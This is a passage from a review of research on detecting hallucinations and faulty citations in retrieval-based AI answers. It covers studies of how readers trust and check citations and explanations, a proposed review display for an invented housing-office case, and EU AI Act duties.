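In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a simpler explanation for much of ReDeEP's success. RAGTruth combines three tasks, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when writing text from structured data, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. The researchers tried a rule that labels every answer in the structured-data task as hallucinated and every other answer as not hallucinated.

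The methods tested also include a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. The table gives the AUROC for each method. The rule gets 0.50 within any single task because it gives every answer in that task the same score.

| Method | All tasks | Question answering | Summaries | Text from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the task | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
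| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Simple probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Overall, ReDeEP did only slightly better than a rule that ignores the answer. For question answering, the task closest to the housing case, 45% of ReDeEP's warnings were right, and it caught 46% of the hallucinated answers. The probe did better on every task, but it may also have learned features of this dataset. On another question set, SQuAD, the two methods' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.51, about what guessing would give.

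A probe can also track the wrong thing within a single task. Dubanowska and colleagues describe one that seemed to recognise true statements until other researchers negated the test sentences, which reduced its accuracy to chance. *RAGognizer* (2026) compared several detectors and found that their performance depended on where the relevant knowledge was. All did much worse when the model received no context, and the best had an AUROC of 0.72.

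Dassen and colleagues tested whether internal measurements could identify bad citations. Two Llama models wrote long reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. The researchers then examined the Llama models' activations at the citation number. Among other things, they measured the size of the feed-forward updates, which they take to reflect the influence of stored knowledge.

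These updates were larger for correct citations than for bad ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reliance on memory were the main cause of bad citations. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was using its own knowledge to confirm what was in the documents. That is possible, but we cannot tell from the size of an update what information it contains, and a feed-forward layer may have other functions when the model writes a citation.

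The pattern also changed with model size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the attention and feed-forward updates pointed in more similar directions when a citation was correct. The best detector for the 8-billion-parameter model relied on the two updates contributing different information. Dassen and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 37.5% over earlier methods, but their data included only 93 bad citations from the smaller model and 107 from the larger one. An office that changed its generator would need to retrain and retest the detector.

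### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss studied the decision to add a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with a single document. In one run the document contained the answer, and in the other it stated a similar fact about something else. The instructions told the model to add "[1]" only if it used the document. After the answer, the researchers compared the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with its preference for a full stop.

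They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into the other to see whether the behaviour changes. Their score is

score = (patched − without support) / (with support − without support)

where each term is the preference for a bracket over a full stop. Suppose the preference is 4 with the supporting document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one head's activations from the first run into the second raises the −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, so that head restores half of the difference.

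Many components apparently had to work together to produce the citation behaviour. Disrupting one attention head, L15H8, removed more than 60% of the behaviour, but restoring a typical head on its own recovered only 10% to 30%.

The question was identical in both runs, but the activations at its word "Uganda" differed depending on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Swapping those activations was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citation may depend on matching names, in a process separate from the one that produces the answer.

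They then changed the strength of the components they had found:

- Multiplying the output of components that promote citation by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Multiplying the output of components that citation depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and made the answers slightly less accurate.
- On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which come with several documents, strengthening the components by 1.2 raised the share with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

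These interventions are strong evidence that the components affect citation. But in the last result, about 98% of the questions still had the wrong set of citations, so the interventions gave little control outside the simple setting.

Abbas and colleagues later summarised the study as finding that shallow heuristics drive citation and run in parallel to answer generation. In the original paper, Van Dort and Heuss are more cautious about the parallel process, noting that they did not map the components that produce the answer and so could not check how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time.

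The evidence for name matching has another gap, because the unrelated documents lacked both the name and the answer. A model that properly checked a document's relevance would also respond to the name "Uganda". A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test, because a model that only matches names should still cite it.

### What this means for one housing answer

Suppose the housing generator did decide what to cite by matching words. P1, P2 and P4 are all about appeals against rent increases, so an auditor would have good reason to check whether the system cites the right one. But she could not conclude that the number came from memory. The generator might copy "30" from P2 and then cite P2 because its wording matches the question. That citation would be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, which requires that P2 support the claim and influence it,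 but not that the generator have a good basis for citing it.

A detector such as ReDeEP estimates the risk of an error, and activation patching shows that a component affects a type of behaviour, but a reviewer with one answer in front of her needs something she can check herself. The table gives invented examples of messages that a system might show the caseworker.

| Message | Evidence it needs | What the caseworker can do |
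|---|---|---|
| "This answer has a high risk score" | Error rates on the office's own questions | Read the passages more carefully |
| "A citation head in layer 15 was active" | Patching experiments on this generator | Nothing useful |
| "Without these passages, the system answers 21 days" | Another run of the question | Check which deadline is in force |
| "The 2025 amendment gives 30 days" | The text and status of P2 | Read P2 |

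The messages she can check most easily hardly depend on internal measurements. For example, the office could produce the message about 21 days by rerunning the question without the passages, several times if the answer varies.

### Closed models

Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights do not let outsiders inspect its attention, gradients or activations. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models also do not expose the token probabilities their method needs. Using an open model instead has the same drawback as it does for removal scores, and Qi and colleagues warn that it would probably make the attributions less valid.

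The provider could make the measurements itself and report results that customers can use:

- For each date or number in an answer, its probability with and without the passages.
- For each risk score, the share of warnings that were right and the share of errors it caught, broken down by task and model version.
- For the customer's own documents, how often the answer changes when someone edits the relevant value.

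A customer would have to trust the provider's probabilities, but an auditor could test them indirectly. She could take answers whose deadlines, according to the provider, depended heavily on the passages, and try value substitution on them. If the model kept giving the old deadlines, she would have good reason to doubt the provider's figures.

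## Studies of how readers use citations and explanations

A message such as "The 2025 amendment gives 30 days" is useful to the hypothetical caseworker only if it helps her accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers have tested citations, source passages, explanations and highlights on readers, but measured different outcomes, and a display can improve one outcome while making another worse.

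| Outcome | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | A rating of the answer, for example from 1 to 10 | Whether the answer deserved the rating |
| Choice | Which of two answers the reader prefers | Whether she would notice the worse answer on its own |
| Source checking | Hovering over a citation or opening it | Whether she read and understood the source |
| Error detection | The share of wrong answers she rejects | How many right answers she also rejects |
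| Time | Seconds or minutes per answer | Whether she needed the time she saved |

Stated trust is easy to measure but also easy to misread. Suppose a new display leads caseworkers to accept 90% of right answers instead of 80%, but also 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%. They would probably say that they trusted the system more, and they would send more tenants the wrong deadline. A simple subtraction reveals the problem:

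gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In this example the gap falls from 50 points to 30. A caseworker who accepted every answer or rejected every answer would have a gap of zero. A rise in trust is good only if readers accept more of the right answers without also accepting more of the wrong ones.

### Citations and stated trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 online participants to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant links, found by searching the web for pages that matched the finished answer, or random links from other people's questions.

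Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. The chatbot wrote its answer before the search ran, so the rise of about 0.4 points did not come from citations making the answers more accurate.

The paper's abstract states that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In a regression that adjusts for age, education and other traits, citations add 0.39 points to trust, but 0.27 is subtracted if they are random, leaving a rise of about 0.13. The paper reports no test of whether this rise differs from zero. The regression also treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which probably makes the margins of error too narrow.

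The penalty of 0.27 is hard to explain. Participants saw only a number such as [1] unless they moved the mouse over it, which they did for about one answer in ten. Those who never looked could not have known that a link was random. When people checked random citations, their ratings averaged 7.55, roughly 0.6 below what the regression implies for relevant ones. A drop of that size in a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by only 0.06. Much of the penalty may therefore come from chance differences between the groups. If so, random citations could have raised trust nearly as much as relevant ones.

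*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, which showed search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews and covered nine topics, including vaccines and gun control. Adding references raised both trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and it made no difference whether the references were valid or contained invented or broken links. Participants clicked more and spent more time when an answer had references, so they didn't simply ignore the references.

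References raised trust more among people with less education. When Li and Aral analyzed each of the nine topics separately, references significantly raised trust for only three, which did not include vaccines or gun control.

### How often readers check a source

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 12 undergraduates using nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students asked set questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged whether each answer was accurate. The instructions did not mention references.

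Hover and click rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references the researchers had rated less accurate.

Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" here, in which people accept answers without checking them. They may be right, but a student who already knows why leaves change colour has little reason to open a source. They also don't report how often the students judged the answers correctly, so we can't tell whether not checking did any harm. The study had 12 participants and is preliminary, as they say.

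Expert readers do not necessarily check much more. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) reports a usability study from the software company Salesforce. The 21 participants all had a PhD or were working towards one. In 90-minute sessions, they compared Google with one of three "answer engines", which write a cited answer instead of listing links. They asked technical questions from their own fields, then questions about public debates, such as whether zoos should exist.

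| Average number of sources | Perplexity | Bing Copilot | YouChat | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovered over | 2.12 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 11.81 |
| Clicked | 1.29 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 3.80 |

The contrast with Google is partly to be expected, because the answer engines displayed only 4.3 sources on average and people using Google usually have to open pages to get an answer. But the researchers encouraged participants to explore the results and click on links, so people working alone might click even less.

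All 21 participants complained of citations that did not support the text. Their expertise helped them notice these problems, but they did not always check the sources. One said of citations, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." Another did not understand the bracketed numbers because nobody used them in that person's job. Caseworkers may have the same difficulty if their office gives them answers with many bracketed numbers.

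Participants also checked less when they expected to agree, clicking an average of 0.48 sources when a debate question matched their own view and 1.72 when it went against it. (These figures come from the paper's table because its text swaps the hover and click averages for opposing questions.) A caseworker who remembers a 21-day limit might accept "21 days [1]" without opening the source, although her memory and the cited rule are both out of date.

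### Whether checking lowers trust

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked a citation in 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. A check meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address, not opening the page. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. Trust was lower for the answers that participants checked.

Ding and colleagues interpret this through a theory of trust as "anti-monitoring". Someone who trusts an answer doesn't look up its sources, just as someone who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over him while he works. According to this theory, distrust prompts the check.

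But participants gave their rating after having the chance to hover, so an odd-looking address could also have lowered it. Or a strange answer might have caused both the check and the low rating. The researchers found that people who had checked a random citation did not trust the following answers any less. That counts against a lasting loss of trust in the chatbot, but it doesn't show what caused the low rating of the answer they checked.

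An experiment could test whether distrust prompts people to check citations or checking lowers their trust. Participants would rate their trust before the citations appear and again afterwards, and a randomly chosen half would be required to open the source. If distrust prompts checking, people who choose to check should have lower first ratings. If checking lowers trust, ratings should fall more among participants required to open the source than among the rest.

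When a reviewer trusts an answer less after checking it, that may be what the office wants. If the caseworker opens the appeal form cited in "30 days [3]" and finds no deadline there, she should trust the answer less until she finds the rule.

### Catching wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether sources and explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 308 participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), and some with links to three real, relevant web pages. The last column of the table shows the gap defined above, calculated from the paper's figures.

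| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources led them to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. But participants given sources without explanations still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and they felt surer of their final choices (5.43 against 4.92 out of 7) than participants given the same wrong answers without sources or explanations.

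Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 did so in all four tasks that offered links. When participants clicked, they were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they didn't. They also took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08) and rated Theta's justifications lower. Careful people may both click more and answer better, so clicking may not account for the whole 11-point difference. Still, the results illustrate that lower ratings can accompany better judgement.

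Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In one example, the wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may be partly due to those three questions.

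In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the caseworker's task. The team, from Australia's national research agency CSIRO, asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

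| What participants could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Explanation by a model | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a manager might conclude that the explanations saved 20 seconds per answer at almost no cost. Error detection gives a very different picture. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the averages in the table imply the share of wrong answers that participants caught:

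wrong answers caught = 0.5 + (correct judgements − answers accepted) / 0.6

Participants rejected an estimated 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and 40% with the explanation. They accepted an estimated 91%, 84% and 98% of the right answers, respectively. The acceptance rate was therefore about 65 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones with either the article or the paragraphs, but only 39 points higher with the explanation. Irons and colleagues tested performance on the wrong answers directly and also found that it was significantly worse with explanations than with the article or the paragraphs.

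Overall accuracy also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 5 of every 100 housing answers are wrong and caseworkers behave like these participants. With explanations, they would catch two of the five errors and reject about two right answers. With paragraphs, they would catch four errors but reject about 15 right answers. Accuracy would be much higher with explanations, but an office might still prefer paragraphs because a tenant could lose the appeal because of a missed error.

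The researchers made the explanations one-sided by telling the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model actually told to look for faults might have helped them more. Participants did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs, but they did put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

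The results also varied by type of answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups for simple answers, such as where a study took place, but for lists and summaries, participants did better with the full article than with an explanation. "30 days" is a simple answer, so the choice of display might make little difference. An answer that lists which tenants qualify for an exception would be a harder test.

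The software chose the three paragraphs by matching them to the finished answer, so they could help a reviewer judge support but not influence.

### Highlights, confidence labels and search steps

Highlights can speed up checking without making it reliable. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that highlights facts from the question in a model's reasoning steps. Across 240 cases, readers took an average of 47 seconds to decide whether an answer was right, nearly 25% less than without highlights. They judged 84% of the right answers correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *HoT* concludes that the highlights tended to make people believe an answer was accurate. In the housing case, highlighting "30 days" in both the answer and P2 could help the caseworker find the rule faster, but it could also distract her from a line saying which tenants the rule covers.

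Colours can also mark how confident a model is in each part of its answer. Li and Aral tested a version with orange for low confidence and another that added green for high confidence. Both lowered trust, and the orange-only version lowered it more. Participants also clicked less and spent less time on these answers, so the warnings did not prompt them to investigate.

The paper's abstract goes a little too far in saying that trust falls whether confidence is high or low, because no version used green alone. A fall in trust could also be useful if people became more doubtful of the statements that were wrong, but the experiment did not measure whether they did.

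Kim and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which some kinds of uncertainty information, but not all, helped people rely on a model appropriately. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges reduced trust and made users more accurate. A confidence label still needs to be based on a sound number, and a retrieval score is not suitable.

None of these experiments varied whether readers saw the system's search queries, so it is harder to say whether showing them would help. The queries might alert a caseworker that the system misread the question. But the experiments with explanations give some reason for caution, because a long list of plausible searches could reassure her in the same way as a plausible paragraph.

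### Explanations that admit a fault

Explanations clearly helped in one experiment. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages and covered the topic well. The other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory alone. The workers then judged the same pair again, this time with explanations.

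In 300 comparisons, workers preferred the better answer 84 times without explanations and 165 times with them. In 69 cases they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Most of the remaining gain must have come from workers who had at first rated the two answers equally.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues and Irons and colleagues, whose explanations made people accept more wrong answers. The results probably differ because the explanations had different content. Łajewska and Balog made sure that every explanation was truthful and described the weaker answer's defect, such as having "no traceable origin". In the other two experiments, the explanations mostly gave reasons to believe the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

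The figure of 165 is therefore encouraging for honest warnings, but it isn't evidence about misleading citations. In the housing office, the equivalent warning would be a note beside "21 days [1]" that the cited rule is no longer in force. The system could write that note only if it had already detected the error in its answer. Otherwise, it would show the citation as usual, without a warning.

Workers did not prefer the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons, even with the defect spelled out. Some chose the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others saw no need for sources when the question was subjective.

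The design probably overstates how much the explanations helped. Every worker first judged the pair without explanations, and no comparison group judged the pair twice without explanations, so part of the change could come from taking a second look or guessing what the researchers wanted. The 300 comparisons also come from very few people. Six workers completed every set of questions and supplied 180 of the comparisons (60%).

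### How far crowd workers stand in for reviewers

Most of these participants had little reason to care about the answers. Ding and colleagues paid two dollars for a task that typically took 17 minutes, and trusting a wrong answer did not cause anyone to lose an appeal. A caseworker is responsible for her letters, so she may check more often. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals who know their documents and care about accuracy might be less inclined to accept a model's explanation.

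But the experiments also encouraged vigilance in ways that an office does not. In the two main tests of error detection, between 30% and 50% of the answers were wrong. A caseworker who has seen a hundred correct answers in a row may stop checking. Irons and colleagues also excluded and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the material provided, so their results describe people who looked at it, while the larger problem in a busy office may be people who never do.

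Knowledge of the subject could help or hinder a reviewer in catching errors. Kim and colleagues picked questions whose answers people were unlikely to know, while a caseworker may recognise a wrong deadline without opening a source. She may also feel so sure of an outdated deadline that she doesn't check it.

The comparisons between displays are therefore more likely than the percentages to apply to reviewers. Two experiments with quite different tasks found that an explanation arguing for a wrong answer made people more likely to accept it, and this could well be true of caseworkers. The share of people who open a source depends much more on the pay, the instructions and the question, so studies of clinicians, lawyers or auditors doing their own work are a better guide to that share.

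## Displays for professional reviewers, and the duties to explain

Professionals know their field better than crowd workers do, but a convincing citation can still mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians with CORA, a search agent that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

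1. Choose an answer alone.
2. Read CORA's answer and its cited passages, and mark whether each passage supports the answer.
3. Keep or change the first answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. But a calculation from the paper's counts shows that the effect depended on whether CORA was right.

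| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

When CORA was wrong, physicians did worse with its help than they had done alone.

The citations may have contributed to this. In 48 of the 92 cases, the physician had started with the right answer. The physician kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no support for CORA in the cited passages, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support CORA.

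Still, judging the passages was worthwhile. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating them saw support for its answer in the passages, and on 65.8% of the others. Physicians who started with a wrong answer also switched to CORA's right one more often when they saw support for it (76.9% of cases) than when they didn't (34.0%).

The study can't establish that citations caused the harmful changes. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. No group saw the answers without citations, and the margin of error for the 8 of 23 is wide, from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also warn that part of the overall gain could come from physicians simply rethinking their answers. Their counts suggest that this effect was small, because none of the 110 corrections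 came from the 44 cases in which the physician and CORA had both been wrong. However, CORA's wrong suggestions may have discouraged rethinking in those cases.

An outdated rule, such as P1 in the housing case, can fully support a wrong answer. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal retrieval, makes the same point. Chanda and colleagues' argument that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer therefore seems too strong where rules change. The physicians had little chance of spotting an outdated source, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that people would judge only the text.

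### Other studies with clinicians and lawyers

The other studies of professionals do not measure whether reviewers catch errors in retrieval-based answers. For *LawCompass* (2026), a legal research system, two annotators with legal backgrounds rated the relevance of the top five passages for 20 queries but did not judge the answers. Precision was 79%, compared with 76% when the system searched with the original query alone.

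*CARE* (2026) measured what reviewers missed, but in medical summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed summaries with and without flags for omitted content. Coverage of the omitted content rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the flags. However, this measure counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

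*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports interviews with four lawyers about how they review another lawyer's work. One compares each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. Another checks for key elements, such as whether all five of a contract's exceptions are there. A third opens the citations and then looks for anything the answer missed elsewhere in the contract. The interviews include no data on errors, but they describe two separate tasks that a display should help with: checking what the answer states and finding what it leaves out.

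The first job can be slow even for a lawyer. As *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) explains, a lawyer can reject an invented case as soon as she finds that it doesn't exist. If the case is real but misapplied, she has to read it, decide whether the cited passage is the court's ruling or a non-binding remark, check that the case is still valid, and compare it with the claim.

### A three-layer display for the housing answer

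The display below is an illustration for the invented housing case, and nobody has tested it. The caseworker sees the first layer with every answer.

| First layer | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A tenant has 30 days to appeal a rent increase |
| Exact quotation | "A tenant may appeal within 30 days of receiving notice of the increase." |
| Source | The 2025 amendment (P2) |
| Date and status | In force since March 1, 2025; status last checked October 1, 2026 |
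| Notice | An older rule gives a different deadline |

The display puts the quotation beside the claim because the first lawyer works that way, and because many lay readers in the experiments never opened a source. It shows the source text instead of a model's explanation because participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues caught about twice as many wrong answers with source paragraphs as with explanations.

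The software should copy the quotation from the stored passage, since a generator could misquote it. In this example, only the quotation includes the detail that the 30 days start when the tenant receives the notice. A caseworker who read only the answer might count from the date on the landlord's letter.

If the display highlights parts of a longer passage, the highlights should not steer her towards the answer. Chanda and colleagues reduced this risk by using a model that was not given CORA's choice. It highlighted sentences relevant to the question or to any of the possible answers. The housing office could similarly highlight every deadline and exception in P2, not only the "30".

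The status line is needed because the quotation alone would make "21 days [1]" look sound. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports that a similar line helped some models catch outdated sources, though it may not help people as much. The status should come from the office's own register of rules, because reviewers would also have to check a status written by the generator.

The second layer is one click away.

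| Second layer | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Conflicting passage | P1 gives 21 days. The 2025 amendment replaced it. |
| Other passage that agrees | P4, a leaflet for tenants, gives 30 days. It is not law. |
| Not searched | The web, court decisions, folders closed to caseworkers, and documents added since October 1 |
| Not known | Whether this tenant lives in subsidised housing |

The physicians usually resisted a wrong answer when they found no support for it, but often gave in when a passage seemed to support it. Seeing a conflicting passage as well might give reviewers a reason to doubt the answer in the second case. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Neither experiment tested a list of conflicting passages, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

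The first layer shows a notice when passages disagree, because the caseworker may not open the second. If both rules were in force, perhaps for different kinds of tenancy, it should show both quotations with equal prominence.

The list of what the system did not search helps with the lawyers' second job, finding what is missing. The evidence for it is weaker, since in *CARE* even flags that pointed to specific omissions did not clearly improve the clinicians' own detection. The list should at least be specific enough for the caseworker to know where to look next, as with "court decisions not searched" rather than "other sources may exist", which is true of every search.

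The third layer, for an auditor or engineer, is the full trace. It contains every query, candidate, score and software version, and the results of any tests that removed or edited passages. The caseworker needs only a button that reports a doubtful answer and attaches the trace.

Chanda and colleagues suggest testing a further safeguard, an explicit check before a reviewer changes an answer. Before the caseworker copies the deadline into a letter, the housing system could ask her to tick a box confirming that the quotation gives it. But she might get into the habit of ticking the box without reading the quotation.

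### How to word a routing decision and a retrieval score

A message about the system's behaviour should contain only what the log supports. The table gives invented entries from several versions of the housing system.

| What the log holds | Suitable wording | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| The router chose the rules index | "Searched the office's current and archived rules. Did not search the web." | "Searched the most reliable source." |
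| Every passage scored below a threshold, and the system searched the web | "No passage from the office's rules passed the relevance check, so the system searched the web." | "The office's rules do not cover this question." |
| P2 was in the context, and the answer cites it | "The system received this passage and cited it." | "The answer comes from this passage." |
| P2 has a fusion score of 0.0320 | No message | "3% match" |

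If the router is a written rule, the display can show the reason along with the choice, such as "Questions about rent go to the rules index." If the router is a trained model, the display should show only the choice, because any stated reason would be a guess.

Retrieval scores belong in the third layer because they don't measure the probability that an answer is right, and Randl and colleagues found that generators often don't use the top-ranked document. Even "ranked first of 20" could make P1 seem more authoritative than it is, so it is safer to leave ranks out of the first two layers too.

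A caseworker needs to know when a search may not have found enough evidence. CORA uses a language model to make this judgment, and it searches up to three times. It judged the evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of the full set of 4,855 questions, and the physicians saw only questions from this group. A working system needs a message for the rest, such as "The search may not have found enough to answer this question." The office should first check on its own saved questions that the warning usually appears when the right rule is missing.

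### Summaries written by another model

An operator might prefer to have a second model turn the trace into a paragraph. Cohen, Houri and colleagues (2025), in *RAGXplain*, describe a tool that writes such explanations for the people who maintain a system. It works in three stages:

1. A model scores each answer on six measures, such as whether the passages suit the question and whether the answer keeps to the passages. It writes a short reason for each score.
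2. Another model reads the average score and 20 examples for each measure, then writes a paragraph or two about recurring faults.
3. A model combines these reports into a ranked list of changes to the system.

Processing 500 answers costs about $3.86 and takes four to six minutes.

The reports are probably easier to read than a table of scores, but the experiments tested whether the advice improved a system, not whether people understood it. After one round of changes on five question sets, answers stayed closer to the passages on all five, and factual accuracy scores rose by 3 to 6 points. These gains may be overstated, because the same model judges scored the systems before and after the changes, on the same questions that produced the advice. On two of the sets, F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, fell by 12 points. Cohen and colleagues attribute this drop to correct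 answers that were longer or worded differently.

They also compared the judges' scores with those of two trained annotators, who used the same instructions. The rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was lowest, at 0.65, for whether the answer addressed the question, and highest, at 0.95, for whether the passages contained the necessary information. Each annotator scored a different 50 records, so their agreement with each other can't be measured. The comparison also covers only the scores, while a reviewer would rely on the written reasons.

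Those reasons can easily overstate the judge's findings. The judge only compares the answer with the passages, so a summary stating that "the system relied on the 2025 amendment" would claim that the amendment influenced the answer, when the judge found only that it supports the answer.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' errors can carry over into the recommendations. If a housing summary left out P1, the caseworker could discover this only by reading the trace, which the summary was meant to spare her. For a single answer, fixed sentences filled in from the log work better because no model has to interpret anything. Model-written summaries are more useful to an auditor sorting through hundreds of traces, as long as each statement links to its log entry.

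### Reading time, confidentiality and personal data

Showing more of the trace takes more of the reviewer's time. Chanda and colleagues left out the 11.3% of available questions for which CORA had cited more than five passages, because they thought physicians would have too much to read. They expected the 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes each. A caseworker with dozens of letters to send may have even less time for each one, which is the main argument for keeping the first layer short.

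Some details may also be confidential. A supplier may want to protect its prompts or ranking method, and the office may hold legal advice that caseworkers are not allowed to see. Even the title of a closed document can reveal confidential information. The second layer can show that the search excluded closed folders, without listing their contents, and name a colleague who can check them.

Logging creates a privacy risk because it records whatever people type. If the caseworker includes a tenant's name and rent arrears in her question, both end up in the trace. Retrieved letters can add details about other tenants. Cohen and colleagues warn that prompts, logs and reports can expose protected information. Sending traces to an outside company's model to be summarised would share that information with another organisation.

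Removing names before storing the trace reduces the risk but makes an exact replay impossible, since the auditor no longer has the original input. The office could keep a redacted trace for routine use and a sealed copy of the original for disputes. Only a few named people could open the sealed copy, and it would be deleted after a fixed period.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The first three of these EU AI Act articles apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A tool that only looks up appeal deadlines for staff would probably not be one. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. If the housing office were in the EU and used its system to judge whether tenants qualified for housing assistance, the duties could apply. Article 86 covers decisions based on most Annex III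 systems when the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

| Article | What it requires | Would a list of sources satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | No. A list omits the queries, settings and errors. |
| 13 | The organisation using the system can interpret its output and receives instructions that cover its accuracy and limits | No. A list contains no information about how often the system is wrong. |
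| 14 | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, and override it | Only in part. Sources help someone check an answer, but she also needs training and the authority to reject it. |
| 86 | A person affected by a decision can get a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No. A list does not explain how the office used the answer. |

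The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same high-risk list, so it is unclear whether anyone could rely on it before December 2027.

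The three-layer display would help meet several of these duties. The third layer could supply much of the log required by Article 12, and the first two could help the caseworker oversee the system under Article 14. None of the layers gives error rates, so the office would still need separate instructions to meet Article 13.

### The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

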